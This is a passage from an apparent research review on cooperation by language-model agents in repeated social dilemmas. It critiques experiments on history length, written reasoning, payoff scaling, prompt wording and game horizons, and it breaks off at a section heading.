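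If some opponents are hostile, there is also a limit to how many defections an agent can safely forget. Suppose an agent plays tit for tat and sees one past round, and a program changes each defection in that record to cooperation with probability g. The agent then plays exactly like generous tit for tat with forgiveness g. With the payoffs in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, an opponent earns more by always defecting than by cooperating once the program hides more than about half of the defections. Liu and colleagues tested their altered records only in self-play, so they couldn't measure how much a constant defector would gain from them.

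## Written reasoning and cooperation

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues had seven models play four games in self-play with history windows of different lengths, and every agent wrote out its reasoning before choosing an action. Cooperation fell in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game as the history window grew. To find out the reasoning's role, they counted words in the written reasoning, had the same models play without writing first, and trained one model on forward-looking reasoning. Other researchers have compared models that reason at length with models that don't, mostly in games with little or no history.

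### Counting words

The word counts cover more than 378,000 texts and use two lists of terms. The forward-looking list includes "future", "long-term", "signal", "forgive" and "mutual benefit". The history-following list includes "risk", "betray", "retaliate", "pattern" and "consistently". If a set of texts contains F terms from the forward-looking list and H from the history-following list, then

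$$\text{forward-looking ratio} = \frac{F}{F+H}$$

With a window of 80, the ratio averaged 0.504 in the 10 combinations where cooperation stayed high and 0.340 in the 18 where it declined. This gap is less certain than the huge number of texts makes it look, because the comparison is between 10 combinations and 18. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B account for 6 of the 10 stable combinations and only 2 of the 18 declining ones, so part of the gap could come from how these two models write.

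The lists also do a poor job of separating thinking about the future from thinking about the past. In one sample text from the traveler's dilemma, Llama-4-Scout reasons that if it undercuts its partner, the partner might retaliate and start a downward spiral. This is a prediction about the future, but "retaliate" counts as history-following. The forward-looking list includes phrases such as "maintain cooperation", which an agent is likely to use whenever both players have been cooperating, whatever it expects next.

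Liu and colleagues separately counted defensive words, such as "betray", "threat" and "defect", and cooperative words, such as "trust", "mutual" and "fair". The table gives the number of each per 1,000 words of reasoning across all four games.

| Model | Defensive, window 2 | Defensive, window 80 | Cooperative, window 2 | Cooperative, window 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 11.2 | 10.7 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
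| **Llama-4-Scout-17B** | 11.5 | 12.3 | 30.4 | 28.3 |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 17.5 | 16.9 | 23.8 | 19.1 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 9.9 | 9.4 | 16.8 | 10.7 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 14.4 | 12.9 | 35.6 | 15.3 |

The frequency of defensive words stayed roughly the same in every model, while cooperative words became rarer, by 7% in Llama-4-Scout and by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents with long records lose their cooperative intent rather than become more suspicious. This conclusion fits poorly with their description of long-window agents as "grudge-holders", since a grudge should produce more talk of betrayal.

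GPT-OSS-20B's word use may have changed simply because it wrote less about strategy of any kind. Its defensive words also fell, by 11%. In a sample from round 500 with a window of 80, its whole text is a copy of the previous round's result followed by an action, with no words from either list.

Models that mention defection don't necessarily defect. With a window of 80, some models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their texts but still cooperated at high rates.

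### Whether the text explains the choice

Word counts can't show that the reasoning caused the choice. A record full of defections could lead a model both to defect and to write less about cooperation, without the writing having any effect. The model could also be inclined to defect from the start and write a justification for it. In self-play, choices can also influence later reasoning, because a defection in round 50 is part of what the agent reads and writes about in round 51.

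An agent's written reasoning sometimes supports its choice poorly. In a sample text from the trust game, Gemma wrongly claimed that cooperating guarantees 10 points, when it earns only 2 if the other player defects. Gemma also wrote that defecting could earn as little as 4 points, but then chose to defect, partly to reduce risk.

The same doubt applies to *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), which examined agents that failed to cooperate even when they lost nothing by helping. The researchers analysed 8,807 private texts from 45 runs and found explicit plans to withhold information or to bargain with it. They concede that the reasons models write may rationalise a choice without determining it, but argue that the patterns are too consistent across runs to be meaningless. Consistency is weak evidence, because a model could produce the same rationalisation every time.

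A better test is to remove the text or change it and see whether the choices change too.

### Playing without written reasoning

In the version without reasoning, agents received a prompt to output only an action, with no explanation. The most striking result was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B with a window of 80 cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it.

For each of the seven models, Liu and colleagues highlight the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation the most. These drops average 47 percentage points. The table shows all 28 combinations of model and game with a window of 80. It gives the cooperation rates in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

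| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 100 → 100 | 0 → 53 | 100 → 35 | 0 → 10 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 25 → 21 | 14 → 5 | 11 → 3 | 21 → 3 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 100 → 100 | 9 → 4 | 16 → 13 | 2 → 7 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 7 |
| **Llama-4-Scout-17B** | 100 → 100 | 70 → 46 | 67 → 100 | 10 → 2 |
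| **Mistral-7B** | 100 → 85 | 100 → 50 | 18 → 17 | 45 → 35 |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-32B** | 100 → 100 | 100 → 98 | 85 → 8 | 100 → 98 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 combinations, raised it in 4 and made no difference in 7. On average, it lowered cooperation by 10 points. Liu and colleagues chose the worst games because some models always cooperate with or without reasoning, which hides any effect. The concern is reasonable, but excluding the seven combinations where this happened only increases the average drop to 14 points.

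Reasoning can also get cooperation started, as Gemma's results show. With a window of 2, Gemma contributed in 74% of its choices in the public goods game with reasoning and never contributed without it. In the trust game, the figures were 51% with reasoning and 6% without.

Whether reasoning makes long histories more harmful depends on how far cooperation falls as the window grows, not on these levels of cooperation. Between windows of 2 and 80, cooperation fell by an average of 27 points with reasoning and 15 without. Reasoning therefore seems to go with a steeper decline, but the effect depends heavily on the model.

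| Models | Average fall with reasoning | Average fall without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Two GPT-OSS models** | 51 points | 50 points |
| **Other five models** | 17 points | 1 point |

Even without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 91% to 2%, and GPT-OSS-20B's in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 97% to 25%. OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, so the instruction to output only an action may have removed the visible text without stopping the reasoning. Among the other models, Llama-4-Scout declined without reasoning in two games, from 100% to 70% in the public goods game and from 43% to 10% in the trust game. (The 1-point average is flattering, because one erratic Llama-4-Scout result in the traveler's dilemma pulls it down. Without that combination, the averages for these models are 18 points with reasoning and 5 without.)

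A model's cooperation can also avoid declining with longer history windows because the model ignores the history. Without written reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma even with a window of 0. Its steady cooperation with longer windows may therefore not depend on its opponent's past moves. If so, an opponent could exploit it.

Llama-3.3-70B's 93-point gap in the trust game with a window of 80 is also hard to interpret, because the agents read different records with and without reasoning. Both copies always cooperated without reasoning, so they never saw a defection, whereas the record they read with reasoning was full of them. The comparison therefore can't show that writing made the model respond worse to the same record. Perhaps writing only led to the first few defections, and reading those led to the rest. About half of the gap was already there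 with a window of 2, when the model cooperated 51% of the time with reasoning and 100% without it.

Chance could explain some of those early defections. At a temperature of 0.7, a model has more opportunities to reach a different conclusion when it writes a long text than when it gives only an action. To separate these explanations, experimenters could give both versions of the prompt the same fixed record, including the same defections, and compare the next move.

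### An odd column

Without reasoning, several models behave quite differently with a window of 3 than with windows of 2 or 5. The table gives the clearest cases, in percent.

| Model and game | Window 2, no reasoning | Window 3, no reasoning | Window 5, no reasoning | Window 3, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma, public goods** | 0.0 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 71.0 |
| **Gemma, traveler's dilemma** | 100.0 | 64.0 | 100.0 | 67.1 |
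| **Gemma, trust game** | 5.7 | 52.1 | 0.3 | 46.2 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B, trust game** | 100.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 50.8 |
| **Llama-4-Scout, traveler's dilemma** | 0.7 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 95.9 |
| **Mistral, public goods** | 100.0 | 74.7 | 99.9 | 71.0 |

There is no obvious reason why seeing exactly three rounds would do this. But the odd values are all close to those in the last column, so the runs with a window of 3 may have used the reasoning prompt by mistake. Such a mistake wouldn't affect the comparisons above, which use only the other windows, but it would suggest that nobody checked the table very closely.

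### Training a model on forward-looking texts

Liu and colleagues also tried to change how a model reasons. They took texts that six models had written during the public goods game and kept those that contained forward-looking words. Llama-3.3-70B scored 12,000 of these from 0 to 10 on how forward-looking, coherent and specific about the history they were. The researchers kept the highest-scoring texts, checked again for forward-looking words and removed near-duplicates, which left 1,843. They trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 of these and held back the rest to monitor the training. They used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

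The trained model then played all four games against copies of itself. The table gives its cooperation rates with a window of 80.

| Game | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 85.3% | 100.0% | 14.7 points |
| **Public goods game** | 50.3% | 99.9% | 49.6 points |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 16.6% | 95.9% | 79.3 points |
| **Trust game** | 34.8% | 100.0% | 65.2 points |

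The training clearly worked, and its effect carried over to three games that weren't in the training texts. It is much less clear what Mistral learned. Liu and colleagues selected the texts by style, not by the final action, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. Mistral could have learned to reason about the future, or it could have learned that texts in this style end with the cooperative action.

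Liu and colleagues argue that the trained model did not simply memorise an action label, because the cooperative action is A0 in the public goods game but A3 in the traveler's dilemma, where the model usually chose A3. They make a similar argument about the prisoner's dilemma, which they describe as using the labels "Option A" and "Option B", but the prompt they print for that game uses A0 and A1. If the printed prompt is correct, a model that always answered A0 would have scored 100% in every game except the traveler's dilemma.

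The traveler's dilemma results rule out the possibility that the model learned to choose a fixed label, but not that it learned a general habit of choosing whatever is best for everyone, which requires no thought about how the partner will respond. The researchers could have tested for this habit by training a second copy of Mistral on cooperative texts with no forward-looking language. If that copy had cooperated just as much, the style of reasoning would have been irrelevant.

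Games against defectors would be even more informative. An agent that thinks ahead should stop cooperating with an opponent that always defects, while a habitual cooperator would keep cooperating. In self-play the two look identical, since neither meets a defector. Liu and colleagues report no games against defectors. Their additional tests cover arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, where scores changed by at most 2.4 points.

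In one sample from the public goods game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B responds to a defection by contributing again, to signal that cooperation is still possible. A model trained on many texts like this might keep sending the signal to a partner that never responds, which would leave it open to exploitation. However, the trained Mistral didn't cooperate entirely unconditionally. In the traveler's dilemma with windows of 5, 20 and 40, 12% to 25% of its runs collapsed as the players undercut each other.

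Liu and colleagues present the training as a test of their explanation, not as a practical remedy. The test shows that training on cooperative, forward-looking texts can prevent the decline in self-play, but not that a lack of forward-looking reasoning caused it.

### Reasoning in a single round

Reasoning can lower cooperation even when there is no history to reason about. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play one round of a four-player public goods game. Each player could keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally, so a contributor got back only 50 of its own 100 points. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. Most of the drop came with the first five or six steps. Asking the model to reflect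 on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

The prompt contained no instruction for GPT-4o to maximise its own points, but in one trial the last of the five steps it wrote was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The request for reasoning may therefore have led the model to introduce a selfish goal.

Li and Shirado then compared models from four developers with counterparts designed to reason before answering. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials.

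| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o → o1** | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking** | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1** | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking** | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Every pair changed in the same direction, but the size of the change varied widely. Only Claude was tested as the same model with reasoning on and off, and its change was small. The other pairs each compare two separately released models, so differences in training could account for some of the gap.

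Vindictiveness doesn't seem to explain the lower cooperation. In a game where the partner had failed to return a favour, o1 paid to punish the partner in 4% of trials, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. Results were mixed for the DeepSeek and Claude models.

Defection dominates in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, so cooperating less isn't a mistake by the standards of game theory. Liu and colleagues used the same payoffs and, with a window of 0, also found less cooperation with reasoning. Cooperation averaged 97% across their seven models without reasoning and 43% with it.

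Once agents could see a single past round, however, all seven models cooperated at least 99% of the time when they wrote out their reasoning. The jump in cooperation from a window of 0 to a window of 1 was close to what theory allows. In this game, writing out their reasoning made the models more sensitive to whether a partner could reciprocate, which hardly affected their cooperation otherwise.

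### Reasoning models in repeated games

Li and Shirado also ran ten-round public goods games in groups of four, with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. They didn't tell the models that there would be more than one round. After each round, they used the prompt to tell each model what the others had chosen and what it had earned.

Groups of only GPT-4o agents cooperated almost all the time, and groups of only o1 agents about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less as the game went on and o1 cooperated more, until overall cooperation settled below 50%. Both models were therefore responding to the history of play. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

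*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer and more complicated game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and started each round with 20 tokens. The agents first joined one of two groups, only one of which let its members pay to reward or punish each other. They then chose how much to contribute to their group's pool, which grew by 60%. Agents saw their own last five rounds and anonymous data about everyone, but the players' labels changed every round, so no agent could hold a particular player responsible for an earlier choice.

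The table gives the average contribution and the share of choices that were free-riding, meaning contributions of 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 30% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% |
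| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% |

Each of the four conventional models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. But o3-mini contributed more when it used more reasoning effort, the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning itself reduced cooperation. This result is only suggestive, because the high-effort version and o1-preview each ran once, while the others ran five times. The high-effort version also free-rode more often than the other two versions.

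The conventional models also had to justify their decisions in writing, so the presence of written reasons can't explain the gap. Another difference between the models must explain it, such as the training OpenAI gave its reasoning models, which were the only reasoning models tested.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the agents' stated reasons. Agents in groups where cooperation grew were 63 percentage points more likely to give cooperative arguments than agents in groups where it collapsed. Agents in collapsing groups more often appealed to the Nash equilibrium or to the benefits of free-riding. As with the word counts, the reasons match the choices, but the same history could have produced both.

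### Newer models

By 2026, the single-round gap between models with and without reasoning had disappeared in at least one large comparison. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on the same four games that Liu and colleagues used, and all six always defected in single rounds, with or without reasoning. Newer models without reasoning may have learned to play the way reasoning models did in 2025. The prompts could also explain the change, because Tewolde and colleagues gave their models selfish goals, while Li and Shirado gave theirs none.

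Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games so that cooperating could be in a player's own interest, for example by repeating them or by letting players sign contracts. The models justified most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest, including decisions to cooperate. Self-interested reasoning can therefore favour cooperation if the partner seems likely to reciprocate, but a long record of defections makes that seem less likely.

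## How payoffs, wording and the expected end of the game matter

Adding one sentence about the goal can make a cooperative language model defect, even when the history of play is the same. Pal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, asking each for its next move 50 times after every possible outcome of the previous round. The options were called L and R, and the prompt explained that a player's final reward was the total of its points. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. When the researchers added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected almost every time, whatever had happened in the previous round. GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated after mutual cooperation.

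The new sentence added nothing to the rules, because the reward was already the player's own total. Many experiments routinely include a similar sentence.

### How soon the game is likely to end

Theory predicts less cooperation as the continuation probability falls. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested this in seven tournaments. Six began with 24 players: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Gemini model and ten scripts such as tit for tat and grim trigger. Every player faced every other player, and after each of five phases, types that scored well could gain copies at the expense of those that scored badly.

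The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each model was given the chance that the match would end after the round, up to 20 past moves against its current opponent, and the goal of maximising its score. It gave its reasons before its move. The table shows cooperation rates, with the older pair of models on the left.

| Continuation probability | Average rounds | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
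|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.90** | about 10 | 63.1% | 80.9% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| **0.75** | 4 | 47.3% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| **0.25** | 1.3 | not tested | not tested | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs the grim-trigger threshold is 0.5, so steady mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in the top two rows but not in the bottom one. In the bottom row, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating, as theory suggests, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than it did in the other two. By the last phase, Gemini had 16 of the 24 places and GPT-4o mini had none.

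Gemini's cooperation rate fell to 2.2% at a continuation probability of 0.25, which is good evidence that the stated horizon affects its cooperation. Hostile partners can't explain a rate that low, because about three-quarters of all moves at that probability are the first of a match, when there is no record to react to. The smaller drop between 0.90 and 0.75 is harder to interpret because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and the mix of opponents differed. At 0.90, the coin-tosser and a script that alternates between cooperation and defection died out, while at 0.75 Gemini kept meeting both.

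Cooperation rates after each outcome of the previous round show more of what changed. The last three rows come from a tournament whose only players were three language models, an agent that chose its moves by coin toss, and a script that infers its opponent's rule.

| Model and continuation probability | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
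| **GPT-4o mini, 0.90** | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| **GPT-4o mini, 0.75** | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| **GPT-4o mini, 0.25** | 100% | 16.7% | no cases | no cases |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.90** | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.75** | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.25** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini, 0.90, mostly models** | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
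| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.90, mostly models** | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| **Claude 3 Haiku, 0.90, mostly models** | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

GPT-4o mini forgave an opponent's defection 15.5% of the time in the tournament with many scripted opponents and 47.3% of the time among other models. The payoffs, the continuation probability and the outcome of the latest round were the same, but the opponents and the older rounds in the record were different. Those older rounds probably included more cooperation when the opponents were models, which mostly cooperated. A forgiveness rate based only on the previous round is therefore not a fixed trait of a model that can see 20 rounds.

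Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue that the models' stated reasons drove their choices. At 0.75, Gemini cooperated 62.5% of the time when its reasons mentioned the horizon and 81.6% when they didn't. But the reasons, like other written reasoning, may only justify the choices rather than cause them. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Its headline figures are that Gemini mentioned the horizon in 94% of its reasons and the OpenAI models in 76%, but its breakdown by tournament gives about 70% and 58%.

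The expected length of the game affects cooperation in only some models. Pal and colleagues tested continuation probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Claude and Llama played the same way at all four, while Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the expected game got shorter. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier research in which models' cooperation hardly changed with the continuation probability or the reward for cooperating.

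How an experimenter describes the length of a game can matter more than the length itself. When Pal and colleagues told Llama only that the game would last "several rounds", it cooperated in 26% of cases after the other player alone had defected and in 56% after mutual defection. When they told it that the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, both figures fell to zero. A 1% chance means a long game, so the expected length can't easily explain why Llama became less forgiving. Das and Dube also used a vague description, telling their model only that there was a good chance of another round.

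Even an announced last round had little effect on most of these models. Pal and colleagues had the five models play each other for ten rounds, telling them in one version that the game would last at least ten rounds and in another that it would last exactly ten. Every model cooperated throughout when told "at least ten". When told "exactly ten", GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game it played, and the other four never defected, even though defection is the dominant choice in a known last round.

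### The size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the game in theory, and the multiplier cancels out of the grim-trigger threshold, (T − R)/(T − P). Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this as a test in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, where any change in behaviour is a departure from theory.

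Han and colleagues had five models each play ten-round games against copies of themselves, with the length known in advance. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and gave the outcomes as penalties to minimise. The basic penalties were 2 each for mutual cooperation and 6 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, it got 0 and the cooperator got 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also ran the games in five languages and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish, which made 10,000 games in all.

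The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors. The last two columns show the cooperation rate of players described as cooperative minus that of players described as selfish, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Persona effect, factors up to 0.1 | Persona effect, factors from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
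| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Averaging the five models hides much of this variation because their changes partly cancel out. The average varied by only 15.4 points across the factors, less than GPT, Gemini or Grok did individually.

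Most of the large changes happened at or below the basic penalties. Small penalties are also written as decimals, so the experiment can't separate the effect of smaller stakes from the effect of decimal notation. Between the basic penalties and much larger ones, the models changed in no consistent direction. This gives some support for comparing results across whole-number payoffs such as 3 and 300, but it doesn't show that they are interchangeable.

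Strangely, with the smallest penalties, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at larger penalties too. The story may partly explain this, because a "cooperative" suspect in an interrogation might mean one who cooperates with the police. But that wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed their behaviour as the penalties grew.

Models' sensitivity to the stakes varied with the language of the prompt. Within each model, the range of cooperation rates was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and four of the five models were most sensitive in English. But these gaps can't be attributed to language alone, because the translations weren't equivalent. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise a reward. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), which used the same kind of game,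 also found frequent defection at very low stakes. In that paper, models that did relatively well in English tended to do worse in Vietnamese, and vice versa.

Han and colleagues compared each player's ten moves with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay lose-shift. Most games fitted none of them exactly. For those, a small neural network trained on artificial games chose the closest rule. The network supplied 94.6% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97.1% of the win-stay lose-shift labels, so these labels are weak evidence that any model follows either rule.

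A more useful analysis asks whose last move predicts the next one. Write p with two letters for the chance of cooperating after a given round, with the player's own move first. Then

$$\text{reciprocity} = \frac{p_{CC}+p_{DC}}{2}-\frac{p_{CD}+p_{DD}}{2}$$

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{p_{CC}+p_{CD}}{2}-\frac{p_{DC}+p_{DD}}{2}$$

Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. In all five models persistence was higher than reciprocity, and in Qwen reciprocity was negative. Much of the record's effect on a model may therefore come from the model's own past moves. But pooling different games can exaggerate persistence. If one persona always cooperates and the other always defects, a player's last move predicts its next one perfectly even though neither player is responding to the record.

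Changing the payoffs relative to each other does change the game. Pal and colleagues gave each player 10 points for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 + x and the cooperator got 0. As x rose from 0 to 10, GPT-5 moved from a forgiving rule to almost constant defection. Claude kept one forgiving rule until x reached 10, when mutual cooperation earned no more than mutual defection, and then switched to tit for tat.

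### Stories and personas

Changing the format of a persona can affect cooperation as much as changing the incentives. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* tested GPT-5.2 with the same strategic persona in two formats, called plain and descriptive. In self-play over ten rounds, the model cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one. The largest gap in cooperation between any two persona formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

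Part of this effect comes from the interaction history, because in self-play each copy of the model reacts to the other's defections. The same change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points in self-play, but by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents. The effect was also larger in self-play for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek. Researchers who study long histories in self-play may therefore be measuring an effect of wording that the history has amplified.

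Describing the game in terms of morality or risk had smaller effects in the same experiment. The largest gap was 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 and less than 10 for each of the other models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise found little change when they presented their public goods game as a community project, though they tested only two models this way. Llama still contributed a lot, and o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before but remained much less cooperative.

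Removing the story may have a larger effect, at least in a single round. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs but no story, and they defected 91% of the time on average. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories also made 14 models more likely to choose the self-interested option. The bare tables of points common in repeated-game experiments may therefore encourage defection before the agents have any history.

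### Playing the game or remembering it

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games, so a model may recognise it and repeat what its training texts recommend. Experimenters can test for this by changing either the names of the actions or the payoffs while keeping the other fixed. A model that works from the payoffs should play as before when only the names change, but differently when new payoffs change which action is better.

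If R rises from 200 to 400 in the earlier payoff table while T stays at 300, cooperating becomes the best reply to a cooperator, and the game becomes a stag hunt. A model that keeps defecting against a steady cooperator in this game is probably applying the familiar lesson to defect in a prisoner's dilemma rather than responding to the actual payoffs.

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) altered the prisoner's dilemma by using stag-hunt payoffs, or by keeping the original payoffs and calling the actions "stag" and "hare". In the ordinary game, over 16 rounds, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated throughout and earned 64 points each. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 31 and 49 points, depending on the version and the prompt. From the altered games, Georgousis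 and colleagues conclude that the models have a limited ability to respond to changed incentives. Good play in the ordinary game therefore doesn't prove that a model has worked out its incentives.

A model may recognise a game even when its actions have new names. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) called the actions "blue" and "yellow" and never named the game, but a model could still identify it from the payoffs. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models often recognised disguised versions of tic-tac-toe and Nim from the rules alone. They played about as well under heavier disguises, when they rarely recognised the game, so recognising a game doesn't mean relying on memory to play it.

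Labels that look neutral can also bias a model's choices. Sobotka and colleagues had to analyse how preferences for particular action letters affected what models chose. Swapping the labels in half of the games keeps researchers from mistaking such a preference for cooperation.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that material memorized in training was of little use in their tournaments, because the expected length of the games varied and the opponents included other language models. This is only partly convincing, since they used the best-known payoffs and labeled the moves C and D, and "defect if the game will probably end soon" is also a textbook lesson.

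A harder test would use an unusual payoff while keeping the continuation probability the same. With a continuation probability of 0.6 and the usual payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation. If the payoff for mutual cooperation falls from 200 to 160, grim trigger needs a continuation probability of at least 0.7, so it can no longer sustain cooperation. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma with the same names and horizon, so a model that cooperates less after this change is responding to the payoffs.

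### Comparing history windows across studies

These differences can change the measured effect of the history window as well as the overall level of cooperation. If they shifted cooperation by the same amount at every window, an experimenter could ignore the starting level and compare how far cooperation falls between windows of 2 and 80. But if a prompt makes a model defect from the first round, a longer record can't reduce cooperation any further, and a prompt that makes the model cooperate unconditionally can also hide the record's effect. Two studies could test the same model with the same windows and reach opposite conclusions because their prompts differ by one sentence about the goal.

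*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* proposes that researchers list such choices in advance, vary the ones that should be irrelevant, and limit their claims to the conditions they tested. For a history window, the list needs at least the information below.

| Setting | What to report |
|---|---|
| **Model** | Exact version, temperature, and whether it reasons before choosing |
| **History** | Window, elapsed rounds, format, and any totals or summaries |
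| **Opponent** | Script or model, and how much history it sees |
| **Payoffs** | All four numbers, and whether they are points or penalties |
| **End of the game** | The exact statement in the prompt, the real stopping rule, and any hidden limit |
| **Wording** | Full prompt, including language, story, persona and goal |
| **Actions** | Labels, their order, and whether the experimenters swapped them |
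| **Measurement** | Number of independent games, spread between them, and treatment of invalid answers |

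## Groups with changing partners

An agent that meets a different partner each round may have no history with that partner. A record of the partner's dealings with other players can still help by serving as a reputation. The students in Ma and colleagues' experiment also changed partners, but they saw only their own earlier encounters with the current partner, so nobody had a reputation among strangers. In some groups, agents can also leave a bad partner instead of retaliating.

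### When a defection is justified

Theorists call cooperation that relies on reputation indirect reciprocity. They often study it with the donor game, in which one player can pay a cost c to give another a benefit b, and the recipient never gets a chance to repay it directly. A simple rule is to help anyone whose own record is good enough. A player who refuses to help saves c now, but later loses b if a potential helper knows about the refusal. If helpers know a player's record with probability q, refusing doesn't pay when

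$$qb > c$$

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, review this condition and explain why the rule can still break down. When everyone has a good record, players who help everyone do as well as those who follow the rule. If these unconditional helpers become common, players who never help can exploit them.

Players who do punish damage their own records. Suppose A defects against a cooperator, and B then meets A and defects in response. C meets B next. If C sees only B's last move, B looks like any other defector. C may then defect against B and get a bad record too, so one defection can spread to players who have never met A. If C can also see what A did before meeting B, C can treat B's defection as justified and cooperate.

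With a fixed partner and no mistakes, seeing one past round is enough for full cooperation. Agents have a new reason to use more history when partners change, but this requires adding other players' histories to the prompt, and each further step back adds more of them.

### Less cooperation than with a fixed partner

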